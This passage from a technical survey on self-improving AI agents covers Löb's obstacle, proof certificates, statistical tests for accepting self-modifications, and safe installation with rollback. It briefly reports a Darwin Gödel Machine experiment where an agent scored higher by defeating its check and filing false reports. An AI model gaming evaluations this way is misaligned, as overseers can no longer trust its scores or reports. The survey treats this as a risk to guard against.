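The agent generally cannot prove the second step. It can't inspect the successor's proofs one by one, because the successor hasn't found them yet. It has to show in advance that whatever $T$ proves about safety is true, a property that logicians call soundness. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out for any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $T \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that it does. Then:

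$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, it is true" only when it can also prove $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove the agent's second step for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, and the rule would permit any action, including deleting all the users' files.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. It also uses three standard facts. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. $T$ proves that provable statements have provable consequences, and that if a statement is provable, then its provability is also provable. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

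1. From the construction of $\psi$, $T$ proves $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, and therefore $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
2. $T$ also proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
5. $T$ therefore proves $\Box\psi$, and with step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

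The obstacle does not affect every change. The faster sum routine is useful whether or not the machine's later proofs are sound. But Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher, and a faster searcher is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are useful. In advance, the machine can establish only that it will have proved them useful. To conclude that they are useful, it seems to need the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

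### Partial remedies

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with an added axiom that $T_0$ is sound, let $T_2$ add the soundness of $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_9$. But each generation has a weaker theory than the last, so after ten generations the agent can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more generations, but still only a finite number.

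Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways to avoid this decline. One uses an endless sequence of theories, in which each theory $T_n$ asserts that $T_{n+1}$ is sound unless the number $n$ encodes a proof that standard set theory is contradictory. $T_n$ can check whether $n$ encodes such a proof, but it can't rule this out for all numbers at once, and this gap stops Löb's argument. The sequence continues for as long as set theory is consistent. However, the exception is a logical device unrelated to why a successor's proofs deserve trust.

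Another method, due to Benja Fallenstein, lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified number $\kappa$ and an axiom that, if $\kappa$ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about $\kappa$ is true of $\kappa - 1$. Each generation then uses up one unit of $\kappa$ instead of moving to a weaker theory. Since $\kappa$ stands for a finite number, the guarantee covers only finitely many generations, though that number may be very large. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved and leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide on changes to itself.

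Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem, because the agent can then put off an important task forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in a model based on formal logic, simple approaches either allow this or can't justify obviously safe rewrites. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed anyway and does nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses it.

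A later reply replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. They showed that it comes to trust its own later judgements in roughly this sense:

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) \geq p\big) \gtrsim p$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the probability the method assigns on day $n$, and $f(n)$ is a later day. If the method learns today that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90 percent, it now assigns the statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method never asserts that all its later judgements are correct. But the result holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The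 result also concerns the later beliefs of the same algorithm, while a self-modifying agent needs to judge the actions of an altered one.

For an agent in use today, the simplest solution is a proof checker that the agent cannot edit. It checks each proof when the agent proposes a change, so nobody has to prove in advance that all future proofs will be sound. The trusted runtime around the Lean proof agents checks mathematical proofs this way. The drawbacks are that the agent can never replace the checker on its own, and people have to judge whether the checker's axioms and code are correct.

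### Certificates for narrow properties

A fixed checker is most useful for properties that people can define exactly. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules, such as reading only permitted parts of memory. Finding the proof may be hard, but a small program can check it quickly, and the user doesn't have to trust the supplier. In a self-modifying agent, the improver could act as the supplier and attach a proof to each candidate, and the installer could reject any candidate whose proof fails the check.

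For a coding agent, the work might divide like this:

| Change | What a proof can establish | What needs a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faster routine for sorting search results | The same order for every list | How much time it saves in daily use |
| New rule for shortening conversations | The result fits the model's input limit and keeps the user's instructions | Whether the model still has the information it needs |
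| New documentation tool | It changes no files and stops within a fixed number of steps | Whether the model uses it well |
| New rule for retrying failed commands | No command runs more than three times | Whether the retries solve more tasks |

Formal proofs cover cases that tests tend to miss. For example, a proof that a change leaves outputs the same would fail if the new version had lost a permission check, even one that never refused a request during testing. Tests also need many cases to show that failures are rare. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a routine fails on fewer than one request in a million takes about three million representative requests with no failures.

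A certificate guarantees only the property that people chose to prove. Two routines can return the same outputs while one uses far more memory, and a tool can stay within its permitted directory and still return the wrong file. In the TerminalBench-2 search, the improver that deleted two lines from the harness could probably have proved that checking the work would no longer restart the completion procedure, but the agent would still have scored lower.

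## Trying a change on a copy first

When a proof can't settle whether a change will help, the system can make the change in a copy of the agent and test how well the copy works before anyone depends on it.

### Predictions, replays and trials

The quickest way to check a proposed change is to predict what it will do. A language model can read the change and estimate its effect in seconds, or a simulator can replace the agent's real surroundings. A prediction misses whatever the model or simulator leaves out. In the TerminalBench-2 search, each of the improver's first six candidates had a plausible rationale, but all six scored below the original harness.

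A replay uses records of earlier work. In the simplest kind, the system gives the candidate the request and the tool responses that its parent received. This fails when the candidate does something new, such as running a different command, because the record contains no response to it. The system can instead restore the old files and rerun the whole task, though Zhou and colleagues note that changes in the environment limit this. Either way, a replay covers only situations that have already occurred. If it covers only the failures that prompted the change, as in the MOSS case study, it can't reveal what the change has broken elsewhere.

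A trial runs the candidate from start to finish on tasks that played no part in designing the change. It can reveal effects that nobody predicted, but it usually takes the most resources, and its results vary by chance. It also misses faults that the tests don't measure and problems that build up over weeks of use. A sensible order is to use predictions to decide which candidates to build, replays to discard those that clearly fail, and trials to decide which of the rest to adopt.

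### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on trials. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model with fixed weights and two tools: a command line and an editor that can view or replace only whole files. Each round produces one new agent in four steps:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent at random from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent. An agent's chance rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls as it gets more working children, but never reaches zero.
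2. Propose a change. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and describes the next feature to add.
3. Write the change. The parent receives its description as an ordinary coding task and carries it out in a copy of its own code.
4. Test and store the result. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

In a simplified version of the first step, an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 30 percent and has no children gets 0.30, so the search is three times as likely to build on the weaker agent.

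Testing every agent on every task would cost too much, so the tests come in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, each agent first tries 10, to check whether it can edit code at all. Agents that pass try 50 more. Those that solve over 40 percent of the 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive try another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, only agents that solve over 40 percent of the first 10 tasks go on to a 50-task test. A short first stage saves a lot of work, but its results can be misleading. An agent that solves half of all tasks in the long run has a 38 percent chance of solving four or fewer out of ten.

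After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Among other changes, the agents enabled their editor to view selected lines and replace a single piece of text. They also started making several attempts at each task and having a language model pick the best one.

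Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with one part removed at a time. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, so that the improver never got better, scores rose early but soon levelled off. When the system kept no archive and always changed the latest version that could still edit code, one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. But the second comparison doesn't show that an archive is better than keeping only the best version so far, because the system without an archive kept its latest version even if the score had dropped.

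The researchers also tested whether the best agents were useful outside the conditions in which they had evolved.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from the SWE-bench search, with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agent, on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent from the Polyglot search, on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

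The changes clearly weren't specific to one language model. The agent from the Polyglot search gained much less on SWE-bench, perhaps because a Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench repair may involve several existing files. Another search used only Python tasks, and its best agent did about as well in other languages as an agent from a search that used all the languages.

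All these scores come from older models. The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and the Polyglot search tested its agents with o3-mini, from early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

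These faults affect the scores themselves more than the difference in scores between two agents that use the same model on the same tasks. A model that has memorized a solution can use it in either the old or the new harness, though a better harness might help it recall more. The gain on Polyglot is also useful evidence because, according to Zhang and colleagues, models are less likely to have trained on that benchmark.

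### Why the best version may have poor descendants

The best agent found in the SWE-bench search had ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that built only on the best version so far would have abandoned that lineage.

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks now, while its value as a parent depends on what later changes can add. A high-scoring agent may have little room left for improvement, while a weaker one may have just gained a tool that later versions will learn to use well. Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to estimate this value. They borrow the term "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley for an agent together with all its descendants, and measure an agent by the best result its clade can be expected to produce:

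$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Since nobody can know it during the search, HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

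$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A solved 40 of 60 tasks and its three children solved 30 of 60 each. Its clade, meaning A and its children, solved 130 of 240, or 54 percent. Agent B solved 33 of 60, but its two children solved 42 and 45, so its clade solved 120 of 180, or 67 percent. A search based on individual scores would choose A as a parent, while HGM is more likely to choose B. HGM draws a random value for each agent from the range that the evidence supports and picks the agent with the highest value, so an agent with few tests is still chosen occasionally.

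HGM also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, and it tests agents on one task at a time. It can therefore stop testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row. With the settings used in the experiments, 800 tests allow for about 55 agents, an average of fewer than 15 tests each. Adding up results across a clade partly makes up for having so few tests per agent.

The table compares HGM with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). All three started from the same agent and could use up to 800 tests. The correlations measure how well each method's guide for choosing parents matched the best score an agent's descendants later reached.

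| Method | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

An agent's own score is therefore a weak predictor of how well its descendants will do. HGM's measure is a better predictor, but the size of its advantage depends on how the correlations are calculated. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights, HGM's lead over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.512 against 0.444, but grows on Polyglot. Each method's correlation also comes from its own search, so the three correlations are based on different agents.

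HGM's final SWE-bench score is higher than DGM's by two tasks out of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. But HGM used much less computing time. It needed 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of this reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to promising but weaker versions, by letting agents from separate lines learn from each other. The system selects two parents at a time, mainly by score but partly for solving unusual sets of tasks. Each parent reads the changes, logs and test results of both before editing its own code. The best agent solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent of the Polyglot tasks. The researchers also ran a version of DGM with the same newer models and a similar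 number of agents, which reached 56.7 and 68.3 percent. These leads are too large to dismiss as noise in the test scores, but a fair estimate of how much sharing helps would require several searches of each kind.

### How luck can look like progress

Suppose that a parent and a candidate both have a true success rate of 50 percent, so the change made no difference. Each attempts 60 tasks, and every result is an independent coin toss. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of tasks that the candidate and the parent solve. A lead of five percentage points is three tasks, and its probability is

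$$P(X - Y \geq 3) = P\big(\text{Bin}(120, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq 63\big) \approx 0.32$$

where $\text{Bin}(120, \tfrac{1}{2})$ is the number of heads in 120 tosses. (A simple normal approximation, which ignores that scores move in whole tasks, gives 29 percent.) Nearly one useless change in three therefore looks at least five points better than its parent.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. The standard deviation of one score on 60 tasks is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 60}$, or about 6.5 points, and the highest of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If all 80 candidates have a true success rate of 50 percent, the best is expected to score

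$$50 + 2.43 \times 6.45 \approx 66 \text{ percent.}$$

In a new test on other tasks, the winner would again be expected to score 50.

The same calculation applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also made 80 agents. If none of them had been better than the starting agent, the best would have scored about 33 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so luck can't explain a rise from 20 to 50 percent. Luck may explain part of the Polyglot result, because the evolved agent scored 38.0 percent on the search tasks but only 30.7 percent on the full set, while the starting agent did equally well on both.

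In *PACE*, the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) measured what happens when an agent keeps every change that raises its score. The agents were small language models that solved school mathematics problems, and another model proposed edits to their instructions. Each edit was judged on the same 40 problems. In runs where no real improvement was available, the agents each adopted 13 to 21 changes. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100 percent of these changes brought no gain, and the weakest agent ended up 4.9 points worse than it started. ZayxShawn compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on one set of data and publishes whichever happen to look significant.

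### Better comparisons

Comparing a candidate and its parent on the same tasks removes one source of noise, because neither can get an easier set. The system can also ignore the tasks that both solve or both fail. Suppose the candidate leads by six tasks. If it solved 18 that its parent failed, and failed 12 that its parent solved, a candidate no better than its parent would do at least that well 18 percent of the time. If it solved six that its parent failed, and failed none that its parent solved, the probability is $0.5^6$, or 1.6 percent. The second result is much stronger evidence of an improvement, even though the lead is the same.

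Repeated runs average out the randomness in how a model works through a task. If both versions run each of the 60 tasks five times, a version with a useless change leads by five points or more about 12 percent of the time, down from 32 percent. Repetition doesn't help if the tasks are a poor sample of the agent's real work, because more runs only measure more precisely how well the agent does on those 60 tasks.

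Testing an agent on tasks that the search didn't use corrects for the bias of selecting agents by their scores. HGM's longest search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score on them from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, a gain of 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that the search had not used, and the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent, a gain of 5.3 points. Most of the improvement carried over, but the agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent, a human-designed harness that scored 39.6 percent with the same model.

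Held-out tasks stop being a fair test if the system keeps using them to make decisions. If it chooses among 80 candidates by their scores on these tasks, the tasks have become part of the search, and the winner's score is too high for the reason described above. A careful designer therefore saves some tasks for a single final test.

Zhou and colleagues add that the old and new versions need the same conditions, so that an improvement can't come merely from extra attempts or computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents make several attempts at a task and pick one. This may well help them solve more tasks, but a fair comparison would give their parents the same number of attempts and a simple way to choose among them. A version can also score higher by defeating the check, as happened in a separate experiment on false reports with the same system.

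### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of test tasks is wasteful for obvious cases and too small for close ones. If the system instead checks the score after every task and stops as soon as the candidate looks better, it gives luck many chances to produce a lead. PACE avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, $E = 1$, and stakes half of what it has on the candidate at every disagreement. The money grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if it loses:

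$$E \leftarrow E \times 1.5 \text{ after a win}, \qquad E \leftarrow E \times 0.5 \text{ after a loss}$$

PACE adopts the candidate when $E$ reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. If the candidate is no better than its parent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected value of $E$ never rises above one. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that $E$ ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the system checks.

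ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among the noisy proposals. In all five runs with each of two models, PACE adopted only that change. With the smaller model, it used about 18 percent fewer test problems than the rule that keeps any change with a higher score. When the real improvement was smaller, PACE's agents gained 14 points on average, while agents that kept every apparent improvement gained 18.

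The limit of one in 20 applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tests 80 useless candidates with exactly that error rate, it adopts four on average and has a $1 - 0.95^{80}$, or about 98 percent, chance of adopting at least one. This does little harm in an archive, because the search can return to older versions. But an agent with a single version in use needs a limit on the errors it makes over its whole life.

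### A budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence and limit the total risk. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. The system then divides this budget among its tests. If the $k$-th test has an error probability of at most $\alpha_k$, then

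$$P(\text{at least one false adoption}) \leq \sum_{k} \alpha_k \leq \delta$$

The shares must add up to no more than $\delta$, even if the agent goes on proposing changes forever. One way to achieve this is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

because $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12} + \dots$ adds up to 1. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test may err with probability 0.025, the second with 0.0083 and the tenth with 0.00045.

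When each answer is simply right or wrong, the test can use disagreements. If the candidate wins $W$ of them and loses $L$, the system calculates how likely a fair coin would be to do as well:

$$p = P\big(\text{Bin}(W + L, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq W\big)$$

It adopts the candidate if $p \leq \alpha_k$. With 30 disagreements, the candidate must win 21 in the first test, 22 in the second, 25 in the tenth and 26 in the fortieth.

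The guarantee holds only if the system fixes the candidate, the number of tasks and the value of $\alpha_k$ before it draws the test tasks. The system may first screen candidates on other tasks without using any of the budget, but every formal test uses up its share, even if it fails or crashes, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The agent must have no access to the testing code. The guarantee covers only the chosen score on the chosen kind of task, so it no longer holds if users start to ask for different work.

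Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. In each round they trained three copies of the current network with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They picked the best copy using one set of images, then compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from another. The first candidate was right where its parent was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954, so the candidate replaced its parent. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points better in the preliminary test, but the counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. Each test of 25,000 draws took about half a minute because a small classifier is fast. For an agent that needs five minutes per task, running both versions on 25,000 tasks would take about 174 days if the tasks ran one at a time.

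The researchers also simulated 2,000 searches for good settings of a numerical program, with 40 rounds each. When the system adopted any change that did better on eight test tasks, 76.5 percent of the searches adopted at least one change that brought no real improvement. With the error budget, no search did, and the average final score rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but this required about nine times as many comparisons. A fixed limit of 5 percent per test did just as well with fewer comparisons. In another simulation, the error budget reduced false adoptions further than the fixed limit did, but nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were changes with no effect, and it rejected more useful changes. In a revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several improvements from their early experiments as certified, because the results don't meet the statistical standard.

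### When the rule is too strict

The evidence that a strict rule requires grows quickly as improvements get smaller. For a general-purpose test that works with any score between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired tasks is enough to adopt a real improvement of size $\mu$ with probability $1 - \beta$:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2$$

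According to the formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point improvement requires about 8,100 tasks for the first test and 13,100 for the tenth. Better tests can work with fewer, but agent benchmarks usually have only a few hundred tasks.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several acceptance rules on agents that revised their harnesses over 30 rounds. They used 200 tasks to decide which changes to accept and another 300 to measure the results. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that are harmful, rather than the chance of accepting any harmful change at all. The table gives averages over three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs for each combination.

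| Acceptance rule | Gain in test score | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0.0 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The Statistical Gödel Machine's rules made no errors because they accepted only three changes across all runs. With 200 tasks, the Hoeffding test (the one behind the formula above) requires a measured lead of more than 19 points even in the first round.

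More surprisingly, keeping any change that raised the score worked nearly as well as TRUST on average, although almost half of the changes accepted this way were useless or harmful. A few large improvements evidently outweighed many small mistakes. This may be acceptable for a research project that only needs a good final version. But on one benchmark, agents using this rule fell an average of 8.5 points below an earlier peak during the run. In daily use, people would have to use those worse versions.

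Unlike PACE, TRUST corrects for the repeated use of the same tasks, allows more errors in total as the number of accepted changes grows, and uses a language model's advice to give some candidates a larger share of the error budget. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes misjudges candidates, but these mistakes don't affect the guarantee, which limits the total budget however the system divides it. In one setting, the final score was 44.9 percent with the model's advice and 43.8 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

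TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings used in the experiments, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30 percent of accepted changes will lower the agent's score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count as errors, so ten changes that each lowered the score by one point would all be acceptable but together make the agent 10 points worse. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction software, where statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Besides comparing each candidate with its parent, a system can check for this decline by occasionally comparing the current version with a much older one on fresh tasks.

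## Installing a change in a running system

A candidate that has passed its trial still has to take over from a version in the middle of work. The trial probably started with no unfinished jobs and with empty or specially prepared storage, so it couldn't test the changeover.

An unfinished task may depend on the old code. Suppose an agent asks a user to confirm deleting some files, and before the user replies, an update renames the step that handles the reply. The user answers "yes" and nothing happens. Stored data may also be in a format that the new code wasn't written to handle. If both versions are active for a while, they may write to the same files and misread each other's entries, even though each works correctly alone.

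Cai and colleagues treat rollback as mandatory in MOSS because its trial copies run without the user's stored data or real traffic.

### Pausing before the switch

Engineers had to solve this problem long before language models, for systems that nobody could shut down for an update. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) proposed general rules for replacing parts of a running system without disturbing the rest. Their central idea is quiescence, a state in which a component isn't handling a request, won't start one, and can't receive one from elsewhere. Replacing the component in that state can't interrupt a half-finished exchange.

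To reach this state, the installer must let through the requests that unfinished work needs. For example, a job may have opened a file through the agent's file tool and need the tool again to save its work. If the installer blocks every new request to the tool, the job can never finish, and the installer waits forever.

Vogel, Bruhn and Wirtz (2018), in *Autonomous Reconfiguration Procedures for EJB-based Enterprise Applications*, turned the idea into a procedure for updating business software written in Java. Slightly condensed, it has seven steps:

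1. Load the new version beside the old one without starting it.
2. Choose the components to replace and block new requests to them, except those that unfinished work needs.
3. Wait for the unfinished work to end.
4. Copy the state out of the old components, and change the database if necessary.
5. Start the new version, convert the copied state into the form it expects, and load it.
6. Redirect all connections to the new version.
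7. Release the blocked requests and stop the old version.

Users notice a delay but no failure. New requests to the affected components must wait for the longest unfinished job to end, which can take hours for an agent. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) argue that quiescence is stricter than a safe update requires and disrupts the system too much. They propose a weaker condition, tranquillity, that is easier to reach.

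Another way to avoid the wait is to run both versions for a time. Existing sessions stay with the old version until they end, and new sessions go to the new one. This requires no transfer of state, but the two versions must be able to share data safely. Vogel and colleagues also describe a mixed procedure that sends new sessions to the new version at once, then pauses the old sessions just long enough to move them. The quickest method replaces a component immediately and ignores unfinished exchanges. It breaks existing connections and can leave the system inconsistent, so they recommend it only for settings and for components whose consistency isn't critical.

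### From minutes to seconds

Suppose an agent stores reminders. The old version records each delay in minutes, so 30 means half an hour. The improver changes the unit to seconds so that users can set shorter delays. The candidate passes its trial because in the trial the same version writes and reads every reminder. When it starts up with the reminders the old version saved, it reads 30 as 30 seconds, so the user gets the reminder almost immediately.

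The installer therefore has to convert the stored values:

$$d_{\text{seconds}} = 60 \times d_{\text{minutes}}$$

The old version stores reminders in minutes and the new version stores them in seconds, so the conversion changes a 30-minute reminder from 30 to 1,800. The old version must stop writing before the conversion starts. If it adds a 45-minute reminder afterwards, the new version reads it as 45 seconds. Letting the old version read the new version's data is just as bad, because the new version stores 45 minutes as 2,700, which the old version reads as 45 hours.

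The installer can also crash during the conversion. If it restarts and converts everything again, the values it had already converted become 108,000 seconds, or 30 hours. The installer can prevent this by converting a separate copy and switching to it only once the copy is complete, or by labelling each value with its unit.

Returning to the old version requires the reverse conversion, which may lose information. For example, if the old version accepts only whole minutes, the installer has to round a 90-second reminder.

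A safer plan is to install the change in two steps. The first version still writes minutes but can read both units, treating any value without a label as minutes. After it has run without trouble for a while, the agent installs a second version that writes seconds with a label. If the second version fails, the agent can return to the first, which can read everything the second wrote.

### Replacing functions in memory

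Self-modifying agents install changes in several ways, which differ in speed and in how much damage a failure can do. The table compares three of them.

| | Replacing functions in memory | Adding tools during a task | Building a new version and swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gödel Agent | Live-SWE-agent | MOSS |
| When it takes effect | The next time the program calls the function | The agent's next step | After a restart, with at least 10 seconds of health checks |
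| What a failure can damage | The whole running program, including the code that would repair it | Usually only the current task | Work that the restart interrupts, and whatever the new version does before a rollback |
| How to undo it | Put the old function back, or restart the program | Delete the tool | Restart the earlier version |

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that reads its own code and replaces parts of it in the memory of the running program. Python normally looks up a function by name at each call, so if the agent attaches new code to the name, the next call runs that code.

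A call that has already started continues with the old code, though. An agent's main procedure is usually a loop that runs for the whole session, so a replacement for it would never take effect. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main procedure as a function that calls itself at the end of each round, and each new call uses the latest version. If another part of the program has saved a direct reference to the old function, it keeps using that function, and two versions are active in the same program.

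With GPT-3.5 as its language model, the agent correctly answered 64.2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 28.0 percent for a simple step-by-step prompt like the one it started from. The model is now very old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the failures are more relevant to installation. Of 100 runs on these problems, 92 had a temporary drop in performance and 14 finished worse than they started. Four runs ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had altered the code it used to improve itself.

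More runs would have ended this way without an error handler, which stops the current series of actions after an error and passes the error message to the next round. Without the handler, accuracy reached only 49.4 percent. The agent usually recovered from bad changes by trying something else or returning to an earlier method. In an experiment this only takes extra time, but in daily use people would have received the worse answers until the agent recovered.

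Replacing functions in memory suits experiments on an isolated copy, because restarting the program restores the original code. To keep a change after a restart, the agent must also save the new code to disk.

### Adding tools during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems by adding code instead of replacing it. The agent starts with a harness of about 100 lines that can run only shell commands. After each step, a message prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is an ordinary script, so the agent installs it by saving a file and can run it in the next step.

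One of the agent's own tools edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text it was supposed to replace. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, reports success even then, so an agent may continue as if it had made the edit. For another task, the agent wrote a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form, which it couldn't easily have done with shell commands.

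The effect of adding tools depends heavily on the language model. On SWE-bench Verified, tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 70.6 to 75.4 percent and GPT-5's from 65.0 to 68.4 percent. But on a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44 to 14 percent. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. This failure came from the instruction to make tools, which was part of the fixed harness, so deleting a bad tool wouldn't have helped.

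On the same sample, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62 percent without tools and 64 percent when only the initial instructions mentioned them. With the reminder after each step, it solved 76 percent, although it made only slightly more tools (an average of 3.28 per task, up from 2.92). Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the agent to write tools that fit the particular problem. The gain from 64 to 76 percent is six tasks out of 50, so part of it could be luck.

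The agent discards its tools after each task, which keeps a faulty one from affecting later work. But the agent then has to write similar search and editing tools again and again. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the average cost per task rose from \$0.56 to \$0.68. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, but the agent would then need a way to install, update and remove them safely.

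### How MOSS swaps versions

Operators often update a large service by running the new version beside the old one and moving users over, all at once or a few at a time. Cai and colleagues decided against this for MOSS because an agent like theirs runs as a single copy tied to one user's stored data. With two live copies, they would have to route each conversation to the right copy or move the data between them. MOSS therefore builds and tests the new version while the old one keeps working, but only one is ever in live use.

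The swap has six steps:

1. Approval. MOSS notifies the user that a candidate is ready. The user can inspect the plan, the code and the test results through the agent, and has to authorize the installation.
2. Request. The agent's software writes a request to a file in a single operation, so that no other program can read an incomplete version. The supervisor, a separate program on the host machine, looks for this file every two seconds.
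3. Restart. The supervisor stops the agent and starts it again from the candidate's image, a complete stored copy of its software. It attaches the user's data unchanged.
4. Health checks. For up to 90 seconds, the supervisor examines the new version every 5 seconds. The new version must be running, must have sent a sign of life within the last 30 seconds, and must respond correctly to two status commands.
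5. Decision. If the new version passes three times in a row, the supervisor keeps it. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work.
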